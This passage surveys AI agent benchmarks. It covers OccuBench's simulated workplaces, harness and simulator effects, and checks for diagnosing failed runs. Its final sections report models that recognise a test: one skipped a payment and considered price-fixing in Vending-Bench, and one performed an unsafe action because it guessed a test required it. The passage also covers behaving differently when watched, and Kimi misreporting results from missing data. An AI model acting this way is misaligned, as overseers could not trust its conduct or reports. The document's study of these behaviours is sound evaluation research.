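Explicit rules make a world repeatable. If a formula determines how many customers cancel after a price rise, a researcher can calculate what the agent should have done. But the designers have to foresee every action that matters, and an agent gets no credit for a good idea that the rules don't cover. A language model that simulates the world instead can answer any email, and writing a new prompt takes less work than building a new simulator, but the model may contradict itself or give a discount for nothing. Many environments therefore use a program to keep the records and a language model to supply the conversation. This works best when the program also determines everything that affects the score, as it does with the simulated phones in τ²-bench.

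A single goal, such as the largest balance after a year, tests whether an agent's decisions fit together but produces very little data. One 500-day run of CEO-Bench cost up to $348 in model fees and gave one final balance, while one pass through TheAgentCompany gives 175 separate results. Those results show which kinds of work an agent gets wrong, but unlike in a real job, a mistake in one task can't damage the next.

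In Latent Space's interview *Reality*, the founders of Andon Labs argue that scores measured in money never saturate, whereas on many percentage tests the difference between 92% and 93% is mostly noise from faulty questions. This is an advantage, but a simulated market has a limited number of customers, so scores still have an unknown ceiling. An average balance can also hide large differences between runs, as it does for GPT-5.6 Sol in CEO-Bench.

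Raising the pass mark on a test scored by percentage leaves more room for models to improve. In the tax part of Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, an attempt passes only if it scores at least 95% on the rubric, and the best model passes on 10.8% of its attempts. Like CoreCraft's scores, that figure partly reflects how strict the pass rule is.

### OccuBench: a language model as the whole workplace

*OCCUBENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to simulate the entire environment, in order to test work for which no public environment exists, such as emergency triage, customs processing and nuclear safety monitoring. The benchmark has 382 tasks in 100 job scenarios.

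The simulating model receives a prompt with the rules of the workplace, the agent's tools, the starting state and notes on how that state should change. Each time the agent calls a tool, the simulator reads the conversation so far and writes the tool's reply:

(new state, reply) = f(current state, agent's action; prompt).

No database stores the state. It exists only in the text of the conversation, and the simulator has to keep it consistent.

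In one task, the agent must drive a delivery vehicle across a city without letting its battery, which starts at 28%, fall below 15%. Claude Opus 4.6 recharged first and arrived with 82%. DeepSeek V3.2 set off without recharging, arrived with 12.5% and failed. The same journey used 18 points of charge in one run and 15.5 in the other, because the simulator had no formula linking distance to battery use. If the simulator had deducted 12 points, DeepSeek's careless plan would have passed.

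Gemini 3 Flash simulated the world while Hu and colleagues' software generated the tasks. The software ran each task several times, discarded those that agents always or never completed, and kept the hardest version that remained. A language model grades each run against a rubric.

### What happens when another model plays the world

Hu and colleagues then ran eight agents on the same tasks with three different simulators. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

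| Agent | Gemini 3 Flash as simulator | Qwen 3.5 Plus as simulator | GPT-5.2 as simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79.6 | 74.3 | 42.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3 | 68.6 | 28.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 66.2 | 33.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 69.9 | 61.8 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69.6 | 65.2 | 29.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64.1 | 52.4 | 23.0 |
| GLM-5 | 62.6 | 64.1 | 23.6 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 53.9 | 54.7 | 25.4 |
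| Average | 67.9 | 63.4 | 29.3 |

GPT-5.2 was the best agent in every column, but every agent's score fell by at least 28 points when GPT-5.2 simulated the world. Scores were likely to fall somewhat with any new simulator, because the filter had kept only tasks that agents could complete when Gemini 3 Flash simulated the world.

Hu and colleagues blame agent failures on GPT-5.2's errors as a simulator, but only one of their three examples is clear. In that example, GPT-5.2 invented two empty rooms in a simulated emergency department. The agent put a patient in one of them and failed because the rubric required the room that another patient had just left.

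In the second example, GPT-5.2 supposedly left Raj, a database specialist, off a staff list. But according to the published record, the agent had asked for staff of tier 3 or above, and Raj is tier 2. In the run that passed, it asked for tier 2 or above. In the third example, GPT-5.2 refused a return because the 30-day window had closed. Hu and colleagues call this an invented rule, although the order record mentions a 30-day window.

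The agents' ranking was more stable than their scores. The Gemini and Qwen simulators put 24 of the 28 pairs of agents in the same order, and Hu and colleagues conclude that a capable simulator gives reliable rankings. But in the table, the GPT-5.2 simulator also put 21 of the 28 pairs in the same order as the Gemini simulator, so similar rankings are poor evidence that a simulated world works properly.

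### Hidden faults and small samples

OccuBench can also make its tools fail. In one condition they return visible errors such as timeouts, and in another they silently leave out data. By default, a run has two faults, each lasting two tool calls, and the agent can recover by trying again. Nine agents averaged 67.5% without faults, 62.6% with visible errors and 53.4% with silent ones. The larger drop with silent faults supports the evidence from CoreCraft's search tool that agents often accept incomplete data.

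Hu and colleagues also say that silent faults are harder than a mixture of both kinds, but the averages are only a point apart, and five of the nine agents did worse with the mixture.

In one example, the tool returned records for only two of a property's 15 flats. Claude Opus 4.6 tried again and got all 15. When Kimi K2.5 tried again, the fault was still active, so it assumed that the other 13 flats were like the first two and wrongly reported that the property met a lender's requirement. Kimi should have said that the data was missing. But both agents noticed the problem and retried once, so the difference in their results was partly luck.

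The claim that each model has its own occupational strengths is less convincing. Hu and colleagues advise organisations to choose a model by industry, but the healthcare scores suggest a set of only 21 tasks. Qwen 3.5 Plus beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 81% to 62% in healthcare, which would be a difference of four tasks. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that the simulator invents values that a real system would look up. OccuBench is therefore better for testing whether an agent takes sensible steps in a sensible order than whether it would get a real hospital's records right.

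### Six checks on a failed run

Before concluding that a failure shows a missing ability, a researcher can rule out other causes in the following order. The order matters because repeated runs are useless if the official answer is wrong.

1. Check that the task can be solved. A person or another agent should complete it with the same tools and information. For WorkWorlds, two reviewers who had not seen the agents' results judged whether each criterion had enough evidence behind it. Hua and Lian report that they agreed on 66 of 72 criteria, and that the review exposed one real gap in the files.
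2. Audit the grader. It should accept different correct answers and reject an agent that does nothing. Successes need checking too, because an agent may have found the answer instead of working it out.
3. Repeat the run from the same starting state. If an agent fails ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 30 failures the limit is about 10%.
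4. Vary the harness and the budget, one at a time. The agent may need a better tool, more steps or more reasoning effort. A change in the score means little unless it is larger than the change from simply running the same setup again.
5. Supply the piece that seems to be missing, and nothing else. This could be a file, a fact or a correctly spelled name. If the agent now succeeds, it can do the rest of the task. An unrelated hint of similar length makes a useful control, since any extra instruction might make the agent more careful.
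6. Check whether the model chose not to act. Its record may show a refusal, a request for permission or a suspicion that the task is a test. If it succeeds once the instructions explicitly allow the action, it had the ability all along.

A failure that remains after all six checks is good evidence that the agent lacks an ability. If the failure also occurs in several good harnesses, the model itself probably lacks that ability.

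In one CoreCraft task, GPT-5.2 gave up looking for the best-selling motherboard because each search returned only ten orders. The task passes the first check because Claude Opus 4.6 solved it. The grader also seems to have been right, since the employee asked which motherboard had sold best and GPT-5.2 didn't say.

Surge AI describes a single run, so GPT-5.2 might succeed on another attempt. More reasoning effort raised the model's overall CoreCraft score, but Surge has not said whether it helped on this task. A researcher could also tell the agent that it can split the search by date. If the agent then counted the orders correctly, it had lacked only the idea of splitting the search. If it still failed, the researcher could raise the result limit so that one search returned every order, and see whether the agent could count them.

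GPT-5.2 also stopped before trying every approach. Instructing it to continue until it had an exact count would test whether it stopped too early. The published evidence shows only that this agent abandoned a solvable task at least once, which is too little to establish a capability gap.

### How much the harness changes a score

Elicitation made a large difference for older models. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a comparison of harnesses, cites a result in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists scores from 73.2% to 77.6% for the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 in three harnesses, but this range also includes the difference between the two models.

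The choice of harness can still make a large difference on harder tests. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code. Most such comparisons rest on one run per setup, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured the role of chance by running seven models in three coding harnesses and then repeating many of the same combinations. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed the result on a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same combination. On a larger set of 447 tasks, eight of the twelve differences between harnesses were within five points, and no harness was best for every model.

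There were exceptions. One harness, OpenCode, scored 8 to 9 points below the others with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it did not continue replies that reached the output limit. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, it beat another harness by 14 points on the hardest tasks. In some early runs with internet access, 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts downloaded the published solution, so Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the internet.

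*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It tested three open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. The choice of task explained 32% of the variation in results, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. The harness mattered more for token use, and one model used twice as many tokens per solved task in one harness as in another.

These results come from programming, where developers have refined their harnesses for years. There is less evidence from simulated workplaces. On 15 retail tasks from τ-bench, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that GPT-4o solved between six and ten, depending on the harness. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 11 tasks in one run and 13 in an identical rerun, so chance could explain much of GPT-4o's range. The effect was clearer in CEO-Bench, where agents earned less when they were moved into coding products.

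Reasoning effort can matter more than the harness. In OccuBench, GPT-5.2 completed 54.7% of tasks with no extended reasoning and 82.2% at the highest setting, while Claude Opus 4.6 gained only 3.6 points between its lowest and highest settings. A test that runs every model at low effort would underrate GPT-5.2 more than Claude Opus 4.6.

A researcher who suspects that the harness caused a failure should look for a specific obstacle, such as cut-off replies or a browser that can't close a pop-up. Trying several general-purpose harnesses may reveal little more than rerunning the same one would.

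### Models that recognise a simulation

Several models in Vending-Bench have shown that they know the business isn't real. Claude World reports that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote of "in-game time" when planning. Claude Fable 5 used the simulation as an excuse to skip a payment. But according to Andon Labs, it also called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", though later in the same run it considered proposing price-fixing. It refused to commit insurance fraud even when the researchers tried to make it.

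Andon's founders also tried telling a model that it was in a simulation and that its actions affected nobody. They told Latent Space that it then behaved worse, and that the misconduct stopped when they instead told models that only ethical behaviour counted towards the score. They gave no figures, but the experiments suggest that some of the misconduct depends on what the model is told about the test.

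In safety tests, models often behave better when they suspect they are being tested. *SayDo* (2026) gave models control of simulated robots and found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, because the episodes that looked like tests may also have contained more obvious dangers. In one episode, the model reasoned that the correct response might be to refuse, then decided that the test probably required it to pour a liquid, and did so.

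Both patterns plausibly arise because a model that recognises a test tries to do what it thinks the test rewards. Vending-Bench rewards making money, and safety tests usually reward caution. The wider evidence is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which strengthening a model's awareness of a test changed its behaviour in different directions, and others in which adding or removing the model's written suspicions of being tested had little effect. Most of this research concerns conduct, so it provides little evidence on whether models also perform worse at ordinary work when they suspect a test.

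Researchers can't rely on a model's written reasoning to detect suspicion of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six open-weight models, and in every model they distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. A model can therefore carry information about being tested without mentioning it. Searching for written suspicions also produces false alarms. *Propensity Inference* (2026) checked the cases its automatic scanner had flagged, and every one from a model other than Claude was wrong or ambiguous.

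These findings limit what Andon's copies of real businesses can show. In a 2026 talk, Petersson asked an agent in a copy of the company's San Francisco shop whether it was in a simulation, and it replied that it was running a real store. The reply is encouraging, but the model may still have picked up signs of a test. Comparing its behaviour in the copy and in the real shop would give better evidence.

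### What each choice costs

A test that represents real work leaves less room for scores to improve, because much of it consists of routine tasks that agents already do well. Reporting separate scores for the routine tasks and the hard ones is the easiest way to keep the test representative and still show improvement on the hard tasks.

Tests with real customers can't be repeated exactly, because the customers won't behave the same way for the next model. A simulation avoids this problem, but the agent may learn the simulator's quirks or treat the customers as fictional.

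Repeating tasks to diagnose failures also means testing fewer tasks with the same number of runs. Suppose a researcher has 600 runs, and the agent has a 90% chance of solving each task in half of the pool and a 30% chance of solving each of the rest. Running 600 different tasks once gives an overall score with a standard error of 2 points. Running 60 tasks ten times each raises the standard error to about 4 points, but it shows which tasks the agent does reliably and which it usually fails. The researcher can then try supplying a missing file or a different tool on the tasks it usually fails.

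The best test for a company that wants to buy an agent is a representative sample of the company's own recent work, with each task run several times. The company should test the exact product it would use, including the harness. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) likewise recommends treating the harness as part of what is tested when the goal is to evaluate the finished system. A high score in somebody else's simulated shop is a reason to try an agent but can't replace this test.

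A developer looking for weaknesses to fix should choose a test that helps diagnose failures and leaves room for improvement. The most useful tasks are those the agent solves some of the time, in a world with explicit rules where the developer can change one detail and run the task again. To learn about the model itself, the developer also needs several harnesses, because model rankings can change from one harness to another. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* estimates the consistency of rankings across harnesses at 0.85 out of 1 for a test of reproducing research and 0.15 for a test of web browsing, though the second estimate is very uncertain.

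Forecasters need tests whose tasks and grading stay the same for years. The tests should include tasks that a person has solved but no agent can yet do, and every new model should get a good harness and a large budget. The tests should also cover more than one kind of work. Claude Opus 4.8 earned less than its predecessor in Vending-Bench, and Petersson attributes this to Anthropic's decision to drop part of the training meant to teach business skills. A forecaster who followed only that benchmark could have mistaken a change in one company's training for a slowdown in AI.
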